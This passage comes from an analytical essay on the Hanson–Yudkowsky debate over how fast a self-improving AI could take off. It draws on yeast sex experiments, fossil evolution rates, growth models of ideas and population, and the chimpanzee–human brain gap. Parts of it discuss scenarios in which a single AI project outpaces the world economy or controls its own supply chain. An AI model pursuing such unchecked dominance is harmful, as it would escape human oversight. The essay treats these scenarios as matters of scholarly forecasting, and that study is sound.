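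This is a sensible point, but it makes the theory very hard to refute unless someone specifies the delay in advance. It also suggests that an AI's first changes to its own design might have little visible effect. Yudkowsky could reply that the delay would be short for an AI, since it might redesign itself in hours or days.

### Whether sex made evolution faster

Sex offers the best test of the claim Yudkowsky needed, because biologists can compare populations that differ only in whether they reproduce sexually. They also have a good idea of why sex might help. If two useful mutations arise in different members of an asexual population, the descendants of those members compete, and one mutation usually disappears. A useful mutation may also be stuck in a genome with harmful ones. Sex can bring useful mutations together and separate them from harmful ones.

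Gray and Goddard tested this with yeast in *Sex enhances adaptation by unlinking beneficial from detrimental mutations* (2012). They kept sexual and asexual populations in both stressful and mild environments, and also varied the mutation rate. The populations went through 300 generations of ordinary cell division, with 11 rounds of sex for the sexual ones. Sex improved adaptation by breaking the link between good and bad mutations. In 2016 Michael McDonald, Daniel Rice and Michael Desai saw the same effect when they sequenced the DNA of evolving yeast. Harmful mutations spread through asexual populations by traveling with useful ones. Recombination prevented this in sexual populations, which adapted faster.

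These results support Yudkowsky's expectation quite directly, since they measure adaptation rather than the number of yeast cells. They fit less well with his account of how evolution searches. He had guessed at the speed of evolution from how often good new mutations occur. *Embracing Complexity*, a review of yeast experiments that start with genetically varied populations, reports that evolution first uses the variants already present and that new mutations are not the main source of adaptation. Sex makes this process more efficient, so much of its benefit comes from recombining variants the population already has, which Yudkowsky's estimate left out.

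A laboratory advantage need not produce a visible speedup in the history of life. Looking for one requires knowing when sex began, and Hanson's date of 1.1 billion years ago is probably much too late. *Genome expansion in early eukaryotes drove the transition from lateral gene transfer* explains that all the main groups of eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus) share the machinery for sexual reproduction. Even many apparently asexual ones carry the genes for it. Their last common ancestor was therefore probably already sexual. *Environmental phylogenetics supports a steady diversification of crown eukaryotes* (Sandin, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) places that ancestor about 1.775 billion years ago, or about 2.05 billion if one disputed fossil is a red alga.

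Genetic evidence also suggests when sex arose. *Eukaryotic Recombinases Duplicated After Divergence From Known Asgard Archaeal RadA* traces two genes used in recombination to a single gene that was duplicated in the line leading to eukaryotes, after that line split from its closest known relatives. If the duplication marks the beginning of sex, then sex arose while the nucleated cell was taking shape. Hanson's third and fourth events would then have overlapped, and Yudkowsky would have dismissed the importance of the cells in which sex, his preferred example of a meta-level innovation, first appeared.

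No obvious burst followed. Sandin and colleagues reconstructed the family tree of eukaryotes from nearly 76,000 groups of DNA sequences, many from undescribed microbes. They found that eukaryotes diversified steadily during a period that researchers had long considered stagnant, though new species formed more slowly than they did later. Major groups were already diverse almost 800 million years before fossils clearly show it. Yudkowsky was right to be wary of inferring the pace of evolution directly from fossils, but a slow rise over hundreds of millions of years is weak evidence for a new epoch in which everything went faster. Sandin and colleagues suggest that predation, partnerships between cells and other interactions drove much of the diversification. These are products of evolution creating opportunities for more evolution, which Yudkowsky classed as the object level.

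*Disparate Rates, Differing Fates* (Schopf 1995) compared fossils of cyanobacteria, which are strictly asexual, with living species. Of 143 kinds of filament-shaped fossil, 37 percent looked essentially the same as a living species, as did 25 percent of 120 kinds of round ones. Some had hardly changed in appearance for more than a billion years. This might seem to support the view that sex speeds up evolution, but Schopf argued that lack of sex could not be the only reason. He gave more weight to their ability to survive almost anywhere, and he noted that their chemistry could have changed while their shape did not.

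He also thought that very large populations helped keep cyanobacteria the same, whereas Yudkowsky expected larger populations to evolve faster, at least up to a point. The two ideas are compatible if cyanobacteria were already so well adapted that few changes could improve them. In Yudkowsky's terms, they had plenty of resources but almost no slope. That explanation is reasonable, but it shows how easily one can use his three factors to explain either result once it is known.

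The clearest case in the fossil record of sex apparently speeding up evolution involves early animals. Mitchell and Manica (2026), in *The influence of reproductive mode on resource competition and diversity patterns*, studied communities from about 574 million years ago, when animals had appeared but diversified slowly. Many of these animals spread by growing clones on connecting filaments. A dominant species that spread this way could not reach all of the best places, so weaker competitors survived beside it. A University of Cambridge summary, *A lack of sex held back life’s diversity for millions of years* (2026), says that sexual reproduction later accelerated evolution. The ancestors of these animals had already been sexual for more than a billion years, so the change was in how much animals relied on sex. The proposed cause also differs from the one in the yeast experiments, because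 asexual reproduction would have slowed evolution by limiting how far animals spread and how strongly they competed, regardless of its effect on their genes.

Estimated rates of animal evolution do show a burst around the Cambrian explosion, the appearance of most major animal groups in the fossil record about 540 million years ago. Yudkowsky had doubted this, as he remembered reading that the explosion looks dramatic mainly in hindsight. In *Metazoan diversification characterized by elevated rates of evolution*, Guo, Roper-Smith and colleagues (2026) estimated how quickly genes and bodies changed along the branches of the animal family tree. Both rates peaked between the middle of the preceding period and the very beginning of the Cambrian, then declined. Most of the branches where bodies changed unusually fast fall within about 10 million years just before the Cambrian.

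This fits poorly with the ranking Hanson tested, because Yudkowsky said many-celled animals hardly changed how selection works. It fits much better with the view he defended in November, that specialized cells opened up a huge number of new designs. Guo and colleagues found that traits connected with development changed especially fast on the branch leading to animals, as one would expect if new ways of building bodies made the other changes possible.

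They also found that the two rates were hardly related. Differences in the speed of genetic change accounted for only about 7 percent of the variation in the speed of bodily change. If even these two measures of evolution's speed are so weakly related, Yudkowsky had good reason to doubt that population could stand in for optimization. Anyone trying to use the fossil record to support him would face the same problem.

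### Farming, writing and the Industrial Revolution

Hanson conceded too much when he wrote that writing and farming appeared at roughly the same time. People in the Near East were growing crops by about 9000 BC, but the oldest known writing, from Mesopotamia, dates from about 3300 BC, so writing cannot have caused farming. Writing also came some 1,500 years after farming began to dominate growth on Hanson's curve.

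Yudkowsky did not really disagree, since in his own account writing came after farming. Most early tablets list goods and rations, which fits his suggestion that writing grew out of record-keeping. Archaeologists still debate why farming began when it did. People in several parts of the world took it up independently in the few thousand years after the last ice age. Accumulated knowledge of plants may have been necessary, as Hanson thought, but this timing is more easily explained by a warmer and steadier climate, which is neither an invention nor a change in how people think.

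The period after writing appeared is a better test of Yudkowsky's claim that writing improved how people think. On Hanson's curve, farming is a single growth mode that continued for thousands of years after writing appeared, which is evidence against a large and rapid effect. A smaller effect is still possible, because there are few good population estimates for the period and a curve with so few modes would smooth over a modest change. The effect might also have been slow, since very few people could read. The Inca had no writing but ran a large farming state using records kept on knotted cords. This supports the LessWrong commenter's suggestion that the ability to preserve information is what matters, and that writing is only one improvement in it.

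Yudkowsky has a stronger case on industry than Hanson allowed. The economic historian Joel Mokyr received half of the 2025 Nobel prize in economics for identifying what sustained technological growth requires. He distinguishes knowing *that* a technique works from knowing *why* it works. Before about 1700, craftsmen knew many useful techniques but could seldom explain them, so improvements soon ran out. During the Scientific Revolution and the Enlightenment, people increasingly used theory to design better machines, which in turn gave theorists new questions to study. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine of 1712, for instance, relied on atmospheric pressure, which natural philosophers had discovered only in the previous century.

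In Mokyr's account, a change in how people searched for knowledge helped to start the largest acceleration in recorded history. That is close to what Yudkowsky meant by a change to the meta level. But the account also includes skilled craftsmen who could build what inventors designed, societies that tolerated disruption, and a community of scholars who exchanged letters across Europe. That community closely resembles Hanson's networks of specialists. Mokyr's account is also compatible with Hanson's point that scientific thinking had appeared earlier without such results, because it holds that explanations were not yet closely connected with practice at that time.

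Other economic historians put more emphasis on prices. Robert Allen argues that British wages were high and coal was cheap, so machines that replaced labor with fuel became worth inventing in Britain before they did elsewhere. Many early textile machines required little science. If Allen is right, the Industrial Revolution began largely because invention became more profitable, and the change in method mattered more for keeping it going than for starting it.

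In the industrial case, Hanson offered networks of specialists as an alternative to a meta-level cause. But these networks determine who works on what and who hears about the results, so they are arguably part of the structure of a society's search. Yudkowsky could therefore count them as a meta-level change and claim Hanson's explanation as support. Neither side could settle this part of the argument without a rule for classifying causes before looking at their effects.

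### Which abstractions to trust

Hanson told Yudkowsky that if he could not connect his concepts to the historical record, he should have other data for them. Yudkowsky answered that the data needed depends on how much the concepts have to support. He said that predicting the doubling time of the next growth mode requires a close fit to data, but predicting that there are no fossil rabbits from before the Cambrian does not. He thought the question of a smooth takeoff was similarly easy, because only a narrow range of curves would allow one.

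The comparison with rabbits does not work. Biologists have a great deal of evidence about when mammals appeared, and a single fossil could prove them wrong. The claim about takeoff rests on the "keyhole" argument, which fails for some simple growth curves and lacks comparable evidence.

Yudkowsky had explained his general approach on 18 November, in "The Weak Inside View". He wrote that if the parts of a problem are precisely predictable, people can calculate the outcome of something that has never happened before, as engineers did for the first moon rocket. If a problem resembles many earlier ones, they should usually rely on how those turned out. He thought neither method works when the causes themselves change, and that the best option then is a *weak inside view*. This means thinking through the causes but drawing only rough conclusions, and only when the support strongly favors one side.

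He used Moore's law to show when a trend stops being reliable. In 2008 he was unwilling to bet against someone who extended it to 2015, when people would still be designing the chips, but he would not extend it past the arrival of superintelligence. He also compared two ways to predict that hemlock will kill Socrates. We could note that it has killed other people, or we could learn how its poison acts on nerves and muscles. The second method would justify the prediction even if nobody had ever drunk hemlock.

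The example also shows that Yudkowsky's theory lacked testing on other cases. Chemists can predict the effects of a new poison because they have tested their knowledge of molecules on thousands of other substances. Hanson explicitly called for such testing on 3 December in "Test Near, Apply Far", arguing that new concepts are far too easy to invent, so people should test them where evidence is plentiful before applying them where it is scarce. An astronomer who explains the vast voids in space with a new kind of matter should ask where to find or make some of it nearby. Someone with a theory about how Einstein had his insights should first try it on ordinary people's everyday insights.

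Yudkowsky asked how this rule would have worked before human intelligence existed, and which concepts an observer could have tested in advance that would have helped to predict it. Hanson replied that this was very hard to say, and conceded that some observers might not have had enough evidence to do a decent job. His rule guards against false theories, but it can leave people with no useful theory just before something new happens. Yudkowsky's method is meant for those occasions, but it feels just as convincing to someone who has misunderstood the causes.

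The next day, in "Underconstrained Abstractions", Yudkowsky turned the demand for evidence against Hanson. Data can fit a theory without favoring it over others, he argued, and this is especially common with trends that have many causes. He criticized a model of economic growth for including mathematics about how ideas combine when the data tested only its assumption that ideas are plentiful. His better example was Moore's law again, which people can read in at least three ways:

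- Chips improve as time passes.
- Chips improve as companies spend more on research and factories, with diminishing returns.
- Chips improve as researchers do more thinking.

All three readings fit the same history, because time, spending and thought increased together. Their forecasts differ if the researchers suddenly think a hundred times faster. Progress would continue at the same pace on the first reading and speed up enormously on the third. Economists cannot choose between these readings just by fitting the past curve more closely.

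Hanson replied that he was asking only for concepts that researchers had "vetted", like those of growth economics, and not for proof. Yudkowsky then asked him to use those concepts to say whether Moore's law would have gone on as it did if computers in 1970 had been able to run a researcher as capable as a human. Hanson pointed to his own 1998 model of an economy with machine workers. Yudkowsky read it and objected that in the model workers became cheaper but never faster. He asked how many new assumptions one could add to a standard model before it no longer counted as vetted.

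Hanson explained that economists usually combine the number of workers, their hours, their training and their speed into one quantity of labor. Yudkowsky considered this a serious mistake for research, because a hundred times as many programmers achieve less than the original group would in a hundred times as long. A laboratory with computers a hundred times faster could choose to run more researchers or faster ones, so it would gain at least as much as if it had a hundred times as long. Hanson agreed that a model in which research responded differently to the speed of its workers would be reasonable.

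Yudkowsky won this exchange, because the standard model couldn't be applied to his question without changes, and Hanson had no rule for deciding which changes were safe. But Yudkowsky's conclusion applies only to the part of research that consists of thinking. Experiments and factories do not automatically speed up when researchers think faster, as he had acknowledged in his example of the chip factory.

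A theory can guide forecasts without predicting the dates of past revolutions, but the forecasts should be no more detailed than its evidence allows. There is good evidence, from both yeast and the history of science, that better search methods can help, and it is hard to believe that much faster researchers would make no difference. None of this shows whether the resulting takeoff would last weeks or decades.

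Evidence that separated better search from greater resources would do more to settle the dispute. Yudkowsky's view would gain support if sexual yeast's advantage over asexual yeast kept growing over many thousands of generations, or if societies with writing produced more inventions per person than equally large and wealthy societies without it. Hanson's view would gain support if population, trade and density explained the rate of invention almost as well on their own. Carrying out the 1970 thought experiment with real machines would be the most informative test. If progress sped up nearly in proportion to the researchers' speed, Hanson's historical growth rates would be a poor guide to what followed. If experiments, factories and the need for other people's discoveries slowed the researchers down, the economists' models would deserve much more of the trust Hanson placed in them.

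## Whether the economy was already improving itself

Hanson thought Yudkowsky's idea of recursion, in which what a mind produces feeds back into the mind's own design, overlooked the loops that already drive economic growth. In the posts he and Yudkowsky reprint, he pointed out that a larger population has more people to think of inventions, and that inventions help feed a larger population. Cheaper transport lets firms sell to a wider region, so they can specialize more, and some of them specialize in improving transport. Tougher equipment makes more land worth farming or mining. He asked why only changes to a mind's architecture should count as recursive, when these changes also made further growth easier.

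### Tools that improve tools

Hanson had prepared this objection in his first post, which described an imaginary company called UberTool. In his terms, one tool "aids" another if people use it to improve the other. Sometimes tool A aids B, B aids C, and C aids A, and such circles are part of ordinary progress. Occasionally a set of tools improves especially fast, in what Hanson called a storm of mutual improvement, but most storms soon end. He thought no more than three in history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. UberTool's managers believe they have found another, and they plan to keep the improved tools to themselves until they can undercut most industries.

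Engelbart, whose team built computer tools partly to help it build better ones, had come closer to trying this than anyone else Hanson knew of. Engelbart never suggested that he would take over the world. Despite his long head start, his tools did not make his team radically more productive, even at improving the tools. Hanson doubted that traveling forward in time to watch a demonstration of modern software would have helped Engelbart much. He asked why anyone should expect a small team of AIs to succeed with a plan that had failed for a brilliant human team.

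Yudkowsky answered on 26 November, in "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive", that the loop existed but was far too weak. He thought Engelbart had overestimated how much intellectual work a computer can help with. Suppose a writer seems to spend 20 percent of her effort struggling with the typewriter but actually spends 2 percent. A word processor that removes the whole problem makes her 2 percent more productive instead of 20. She still has to come up with good sentences and arguments in her brain, which the word processor cannot change.

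Most of the remaining gain would not speed up the team's own progress, because Engelbart depended on chips, electricity and discoveries that other people supplied. If a team makes only 1 percent of the progress it uses, a 50 percent improvement in its own work speeds up its overall progress by 0.5 percent. Yudkowsky noted that companies and universities routinely slow their scientists down by more than that.

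Hanson asked whether Yudkowsky really believed that an office worker with modern computers was only 10 percent more productive than one in 1950. Yudkowsky said he cared only about gains that people could reinvest in making better tools, and he doubted that computer science would be very far behind if nobody had invented the mouse. Some good programmers still preferred Emacs, a text editor that works without a mouse.

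The percentages are invented, but they explain Engelbart's failure well. By the same reasoning, an AI project that buys its chips, rents its power and reads its competitors' papers is in much the same position as Engelbart. Yudkowsky accepted this and wrote the next day that a project can pull ahead only to the extent that it has "swallowed" its own supply chain. He guessed that a modern computer sent back to 1950 would not let its owner conquer the world, because nobody there could manufacture another. A factory that could build copies of itself and design its own products would be much more dangerous.

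### The Intel test

A reader kept telling Yudkowsky that Moore's law was already recursive, because chip engineers use computers to design chips. Yudkowsky proposed testing this with two hypothetical cases. In the first, Intel's engineers in 2008 had to work with computers from 1998. In the second, they received computers from 2018, in sealed boxes that revealed nothing about how to build them. If computing power strongly drives chip research, progress should be far slower in the first case and far faster in the second.

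Yudkowsky expected little to happen in either case. He guessed that the number of transistors might double every 17 or 19 months instead of every 18. Ten years of Moore's law multiplies computing power by about a hundred, so if he was right, a hundredfold increase would speed up the research by about 6 percent. If the researchers themselves ran on the chips, the same increase would make them think a hundred times as fast.

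He had no figures from Intel and invited anyone who worked there to correct him. His guess may well be too low, since chipmakers were already using large computing clusters to work out the patterns they print on silicon. But the true effect would have to be enormously larger to resemble the effect of having researchers who run on their own chips.

Hanson did not dispute the guess, but he objected that Yudkowsky had given no rule for separating a "tremendous" influence from a "fractional" one, except perhaps in a very simple model. He also warned that it is easy to build models that predict explosive growth. An entrepreneur could survey many possible demand curves and find that about half stay flat while the rest shoot upward. If the upward ones would turn a million dollars into billions, he could call his company a good investment even if the chance of such growth were one in a thousand.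 Experienced investors ignore these "hockey-stick" forecasts because hardly any companies grow like that.

Yudkowsky agreed that most AIs would not take off, but pointed out that a few companies, such as Google, do achieve the sudden, steep growth they forecast. He thought many diminishing returns in human economies came from bad incentives, clumsy organizations, regulation and taxes, which would not affect a single mind. Hanson replied that people also make the easiest improvements first. That applies to a single mind as much as to an economy, so the strength of a self-improvement loop depends on how quickly the remaining improvements get harder to find.

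### Where economists put discoveries

Growth economists had studied this question for decades, but Yudkowsky did not know that at first. On 24 November he wrote that economists seemed to leave the origin of discoveries to "black-box engineers and scientists", and asked readers to correct him if he was wrong. Hanson and another commenter pointed him to *endogenous growth theory*, which treats new technology as something an economy produces. Yudkowsky replied that they had answered his challenge, and he retracted his words.

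His description did fit an older theory. In the 1950s Robert Solow modeled technology as improving at a fixed rate, however rich or poor the economy was. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, treats technology as something the economy invests in, like everything else. Suppose an economy has one unit each of workers, machines, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it doubles all four. Doubling the workers, machines and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. The economy now invests four times as much as before, so each input triples, from 2 units to 6, and output rises ninefold, to 36.

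Technology has this effect because everyone can use an idea at once. A second farm needs a second plow, but it does not need anyone to invent the plow again. Roodman's example assumes that a unit of investment always buys the same amount of new technology. A more general equation lets that vary:

dA/dt = A^φ × L

Here A is the stock of useful ideas, L is the number of researchers, and φ (phi) measures how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. If φ is 1, the same number of researchers always adds the same *percentage* to the stock. If φ is 0, they always add the same *amount*, which is a smaller and smaller percentage as the stock grows. If φ is negative, earlier discoveries make new ones so much harder to find that even the amount shrinks.

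The table uses a φ of 0.5 and scales the equation so that ideas initially grow by 1 percent a year. The columns differ only in what happens to the number of researchers.

| Stock of ideas grows from | Researchers stay the same | Researchers increase by 0.5 percent a year | Researchers increase in proportion to ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 83 years | 69 years | 59 years |
| 2 to 4 | 117 years | 69 years | 41 years |
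| 4 to 8 | 166 years | 69 years | 29 years |
| 8 to 16 | 234 years | 69 years | 21 years |

With a fixed number of researchers, each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before. If the number of researchers grows steadily, growth stays exponential. In the last column, new ideas lead to more researchers, who produce more ideas, and the curve reaches infinity after 200 years.

This gives Hanson the dividing line he asked for, at least in a simple model. Suppose the number of researchers rises with the stock of ideas to the power b. Growth slows if φ + b is below 1, stays exponential if it is exactly 1, and explodes if it is above 1. Whether a loop is strong, meaning that it outweighs the rising difficulty of the work, depends on all the loops together, so a weak one can still push the total above 1 when the others have brought it close. In Yudkowsky's test, computers add only about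 0.01 to b.

### When more food meant more people

For most of history, the economy may have been well above this line. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, combined the equation for ideas with Thomas Malthus's view that better technology leads to more people, not richer ones. The larger population then includes more people lucky or clever enough to invent something.

The number of extra people that better technology can support depends on how much land limits production. If land accounts for a third of production, population rises with the cube of technology (b = 3), so doubling technology supports eight times as many people. Growth then explodes if φ is above minus 2. Kremer's simplest version assumes that φ is 1 and predicts that the growth rate of population is proportional to population.

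He tested this with estimates of world population from one million BC to 1990, divided into 37 periods. Annual population growth was about half a percentage point higher for each additional billion people. Population size explained 92 percent of the variation in growth rates, or 62 percent when he gave longer periods more weight. The relationship also appeared in three other sets of estimates. The close fit is less impressive than it sounds because the recent periods, with billions of people and rapid growth, have a large influence on it.

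Kremer also found a natural experiment. When the ice sheets melted around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut the Americas, Australia and Tasmania off from the Old World and from one another. If population density was about the same everywhere at first, the larger regions had more inventors, so they should have advanced faster and become more densely populated by 1500. He fitted the model to the density of the Old World and used it to predict the densities of the other regions.

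| Region | Land (million square km) | People per square km around 1500 | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | used for the fit |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |

The five places rank in the same order by technology as by size. The Americas had cities, farming and elaborate calendars. Australia had hunter-gatherers with boomerangs and spear-throwers, and Tasmania had neither of those tools. Flinders Island covers about 680 square kilometers, and its last inhabitants died out some 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Kremer calculated that the places had a 1 in 120 chance of falling in this order at random.

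However, the prediction for the Americas is more than six times too low, and these regions differed in other ways. The Old World had horses, cattle and wheat, which made farming more productive regardless of how many inventors lived there. Five regions are too few to separate the effect of that advantage from the effect of population.

Yudkowsky doubted that a hundred times as many farmers had produced anything like a hundred times as much useful thought. Kremer, however, concluded that total research must have increased at least roughly in proportion to population, because population growth could not otherwise have sped up as it did. If he is right, adding brains of the same design greatly improved humanity's search.

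The loop later broke because people began to have fewer children as they became richer, so more output stopped producing more inventors. Kremer's model allows for this, unlike a famous earlier forecast. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues extended a similar curve and announced, apparently as a joke, that world population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Roodman notes that the population growth rate instead peaked in 1968 and had fallen by half by 2020.

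### Whether ideas run out

Once population stops responding to output, growth depends much more on φ. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) measured how much research it takes to sustain progress in several industries, products and firms. It found that research effort was rising steeply while its productivity fell. Doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. EdCentral quotes the paper's estimate that, for the United States as a whole, research effort must double every 13 years just to keep income per person growing at a constant rate.

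These results depend on how research productivity is measured. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* explains that the calculation divides the percentage growth in some measure of technology by the number of researchers. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions why constant percentage growth should be the benchmark. Each doubling adds more transistors than the last, so an engineer today adds far more than one did in 1971. This criticism affects what it means for ideas to get "harder" to find, but it does not change the forecast, because the equation uses only the number of researchers each doubling takes.

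Those numbers are very different for chips and for the whole economy. Chip density doubled about twenty times while the number of researchers grew 18-fold, so each doubling took about 15 percent more researchers than the last. That corresponds to a φ of about 0.8. Yudkowsky's imaginary chip researchers, who run on their own chips, could easily overcome this rise in difficulty. Their speed would become infinite after about 42 months, compared with 36 if the difficulty didn't rise.

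Suppose American income per person grows by 2 percent a year and so doubles every 35 years. If research effort must double every 13 years to sustain that growth, each doubling of income takes about 6.5 times as much research as the one before, and φ is about minus 1.7. If researchers became twice as fast with every doubling, each doubling would still take more than three times as long as the last. But in Malthus's world each doubling brought eight times as many people, which would have been enough to offset even this rise in difficulty. So by this measure the old feedback loop through population was stronger than the loop through a machine whose research speed only keeps pace with technology.

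This comparison assumes that ideas became harder to find at the same rate in ancient times as they do now, and nobody knows whether they did. It also treats all research as one activity, but the relevant figure for a self-improving AI is the one for AI research. That figure may be closer to the one for chips than to the one for the whole economy.

The supply of possible ideas is unlikely to limit economic growth. Martin Weitzman, in *Recombinant Growth* (1998), modeled new ideas as combinations of old ones. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* gives his example of Thomas Edison, who tried thousands of materials in his light bulb before he found a filament that worked. A successful combination becomes an ingredient for others. Ten ideas make 45 possible pairs, and a thousand make nearly half a million. There are soon more pairs than people could investigate, so Weitzman concluded that the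 ultimate limit on growth is the capacity to turn promising combinations into something usable.

Hanson recommended this paper to Yudkowsky, but both could claim support from it. It describes how knowledge throughout an economy helps produce more knowledge, with no change to anyone's brain. It also identifies the shortage of people to develop ideas as the main obstacle, and a large supply of capable AIs would relieve that shortage.

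In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, Charles Jones makes the growth rate depend on combinations again. Suppose that people can combine any selection of ingredients, and that the quality of the resulting recipes follows the same kind of distribution that Yudkowsky assumed for favorable mutations. Ten ingredients allow about a thousand recipes and twenty allow about a million, but the best of the million is only about twice as good as the best of the thousand. With ideas, though, the number of recipes grows fast enough to make up for this, so steady exponential growth in the number of ingredients gives steady exponential growth in the quality of the best recipe.

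### Steps or one smooth curve

Kremer's loop suggests that growth might have sped up through a single process that became faster as it became larger. The farming and industrial revolutions would then be parts of one acceleration and need no separate explanation. Yudkowsky instead saw new kinds of optimizer, and Hanson saw a few steady growth modes with jumps between them.

Roodman makes the most careful case for a smooth curve. He estimated gross world product from 10,000 BC, when four million people each lived on the equivalent of $400 a year, to 2019, when it was about $74 trillion. He then fitted an equation in which the growth rate can rise with output and random shocks push the economy up or down. A plague, for example, can have lasting effects because it leaves a smaller economy, which then grows more slowly.

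Roodman ran the fitted equation 10,000 times from the first data point. The real history mostly stayed between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated histories. Output eventually became infinite in almost every run, although the date varied by thousands of years. When he started the runs from 2019, the median date was 2047, give or take 16 years. Roodman did not believe that output would become infinite. When he added natural resources that the economy could use up, output in one simulation shot upward and then collapsed. He took the infinities as a sign that long-run growth is unstable and that some neglected factor would eventually matter.

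His own tests also found a step change in growth. When he fitted the equation only to data through 1700, it gave roughly a 5 percent chance that output in 1820 would be as high as it actually was. Growth from 1820 to 1870 and from 1870 to 1913 was also much faster than the earlier data implied, so he concluded that the nineteenth century had broken with the past. Since 1990 growth has been slower and steadier than the equation predicts. This fits the break in the population loop, but it makes the equation's date of 2047 a poor forecast.

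The test could not show whether farming was also a step, because farming began between Roodman's first two data points, 10,000 BC and 5000 BC.

Kremer estimates that world population grew from about 7 million in 4000 BC to 170 million in AD 1, or 0.08 percent a year. From then until 1600 it grew by 0.073 percent a year. The average population was about six times as large in the second period, so under Kremer's simplest rule the growth rate should have been about six times as high, but it was slightly lower. These rates correspond to doubling times of about 870 and 950 years, on either side of the 909 years that Hanson estimated for his farming mode.

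The figures are too rough to support much, although they look like good evidence for Hanson. Those from before about 200 BC come from archaeology and comparisons with recent societies, not censuses. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose estimates Kremer and Roodman both used, admitted that their early figures were hypothetical. According to Kremer, they also believed that population jumped after major inventions and then leveled off. If that belief affected their estimates, it produced some of the steps in the data. The Mongol invasions and the Black Death could also have hidden an acceleration in the second period.

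Hanson treated farming and industry as steps in the growth rate and used them to forecast another sudden jump. If growth instead accelerated smoothly, they don't establish a fixed size for such jumps, and the forecast depends on whether the old feedback loop resumes, in which more output led to more people, who found more ideas. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) notes that income per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for 150 years, although world output accelerated over the previous 10,000. He explains in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* that both patterns are possible if ideas get harder to find. Growth accelerates when more output leads to more people, but otherwise the population must grow steadily just to keep growth exponential. The link between output and population broke when richer people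 had fewer children, and an economy that could build workers would restore it.

### AI as a supply of researchers

In these models, an AI that can do a person's job counts as labor, and investment can add more of it. If machines did all the work, output would rise with the number of machines, and the economy could invest part of that output in building more. This would produce exponential growth even if technology stayed the same. Suppose the number of machines grows by 20 percent a year. If better technology doubles what each machine produces, and the economy invests the same share of output, the number grows by 40 percent a year. If some of the machines also do research, technology keeps improving and the growth rate keeps rising.

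In theory, this economy reaches infinity in a finite time for any φ below 1, even a strongly negative one. Ideas becoming harder to find only delays this, because the number of machines can grow without waiting for new ideas, so b is no longer a fixed number that rising difficulty could outweigh. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones worked out several cases of this kind in 2017. They also showed how sharply the result depends on *full* automation. If a tenth of the work still needs people and nothing can substitute for it, making the rest instantaneous speeds up the whole by at most ten times. Land, energy and the time that experiments take could impose similar limits.

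Newer models add some of the missing obstacles. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI published GATE, which links spending on computing to the share of tasks that AI can do and feeds the resulting output back into investment and research. It includes the extra cost of expanding quickly. Users choose many of the assumptions, so they can use the model to work out what a view about automation implies, but not whether the view is correct.

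Yudkowsky was therefore wrong if he meant that the past had no strong loop from the products of human thought back to their source. Better ideas probably led to more thinkers for thousands of years. His claim is much stronger if it is about delays. A child takes about two decades to become a worker, and world population has never grown faster than about 2.1 percent a year. People can copy a trained AI as fast as they can find computers to run it on. As in Fermi's pile, the same multiplication per generation produces much faster growth when generations are shorter.

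The economists' models fit a fast worldwide takeoff more easily than a local one, because in them ideas spread to everyone and the whole world's output pays for more research. Even if the loop were faster, any AI company that made only a small part of the progress it used would still face Engelbart's difficulty.

The past loop most clearly lacked better minds, as opposed to more or faster ones. In 2013 Yudkowsky complained that Hanson's equations covered computers becoming human-level workers but not an agent smarter than any human. An economist could answer that one such agent counts as some large number of ordinary researchers, and enter that number as L. This works if enough ordinary researchers could eventually make the same discoveries. Yudkowsky thought they often could not, just as no number of chimpanzees could do the work of one human scientist. We cannot test this against economic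 history, because everyone who contributed to it had a human brain.

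## What the evolution of human intelligence shows about sudden gains

Evolution, unlike economic growth, has produced much better minds at least once. Humans and chimpanzees had a common ancestor about six million years ago, and only the human lineage built cities and spacecraft. When Yudkowsky defended his view in 2013, he gave this as his first evidence for expecting an intelligence explosion.

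### From chimpanzees to humans

In the dialogue "Surprised by Brains", the skeptic says that brains must eventually run into diminishing returns. The believer asks why, then, brains have been growing steadily larger. The skeptic attributes this to sexual selection, and asks why chimpanzees wouldn't keep up with humans, since they share 95 percent of our genes and so should be 95 percent as good at trading ideas. This estimate is badly wrong, as readers know, though it sounds reasonable. The believer has no firm answer. He suggests that learning may compound during childhood, or that thought may be like a flying machine that stays on the ground until the last gear is in place.

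Yudkowsky gave the argument in its full form on 1 and 2 December 2008 and refined it in his 2013 report. It has four steps:

1. Natural selection worked on animal brains with roughly constant resources and efficiency, and without insight.
2. Brains improved at a steady or slightly rising rate. The step from *Homo erectus*, which appeared about two million years ago, to modern humans did not take ten times as long as the step before it.
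3. A human brain is only three to four times as large as a chimpanzee's and has nearly the same layout, but humans can do vastly more.
4. The search for better brains therefore did not meet steeply diminishing returns, at least up to the human level.

He drew a second conclusion from the same comparison. The gap between the two species "lightly suggests" that general intelligence has a threshold, beyond which a few last changes make a mind far more powerful. Steady returns require brains to have improved smoothly, while a threshold requires a sudden jump in what they could do. Both could have happened, but evidence for one is not evidence for the other. Yudkowsky admitted that a few million years allow time for a long series of adaptations rather than a single missing piece. He also cited a sudden improvement in human tools some tens of thousands of years ago, though newer finds had already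 cast doubt on it.

### What a factor of four can show

Yudkowsky used brain size mainly to answer people who think that each further gain in intelligence of the same size requires several times as much computing power as the last. He pointed out that humans did not need brains a hundred times as large as a chimpanzee's.

One objection is that a factor of four shows too little. It amounts to two doublings, and nobody has an agreed scale for how much ability rose over them. Suppose that a chimpanzee scores 1 on some scale and a human scores 10. Very different curves pass through both points:

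| How ability depends on brain size | Chimpanzee's size | 4 times | 16 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each quadrupling multiplies it by ten | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| It rises in a straight line | 1 | 10 | 46 |
| Each doubling adds the same amount | 1 | 10 | 19 |
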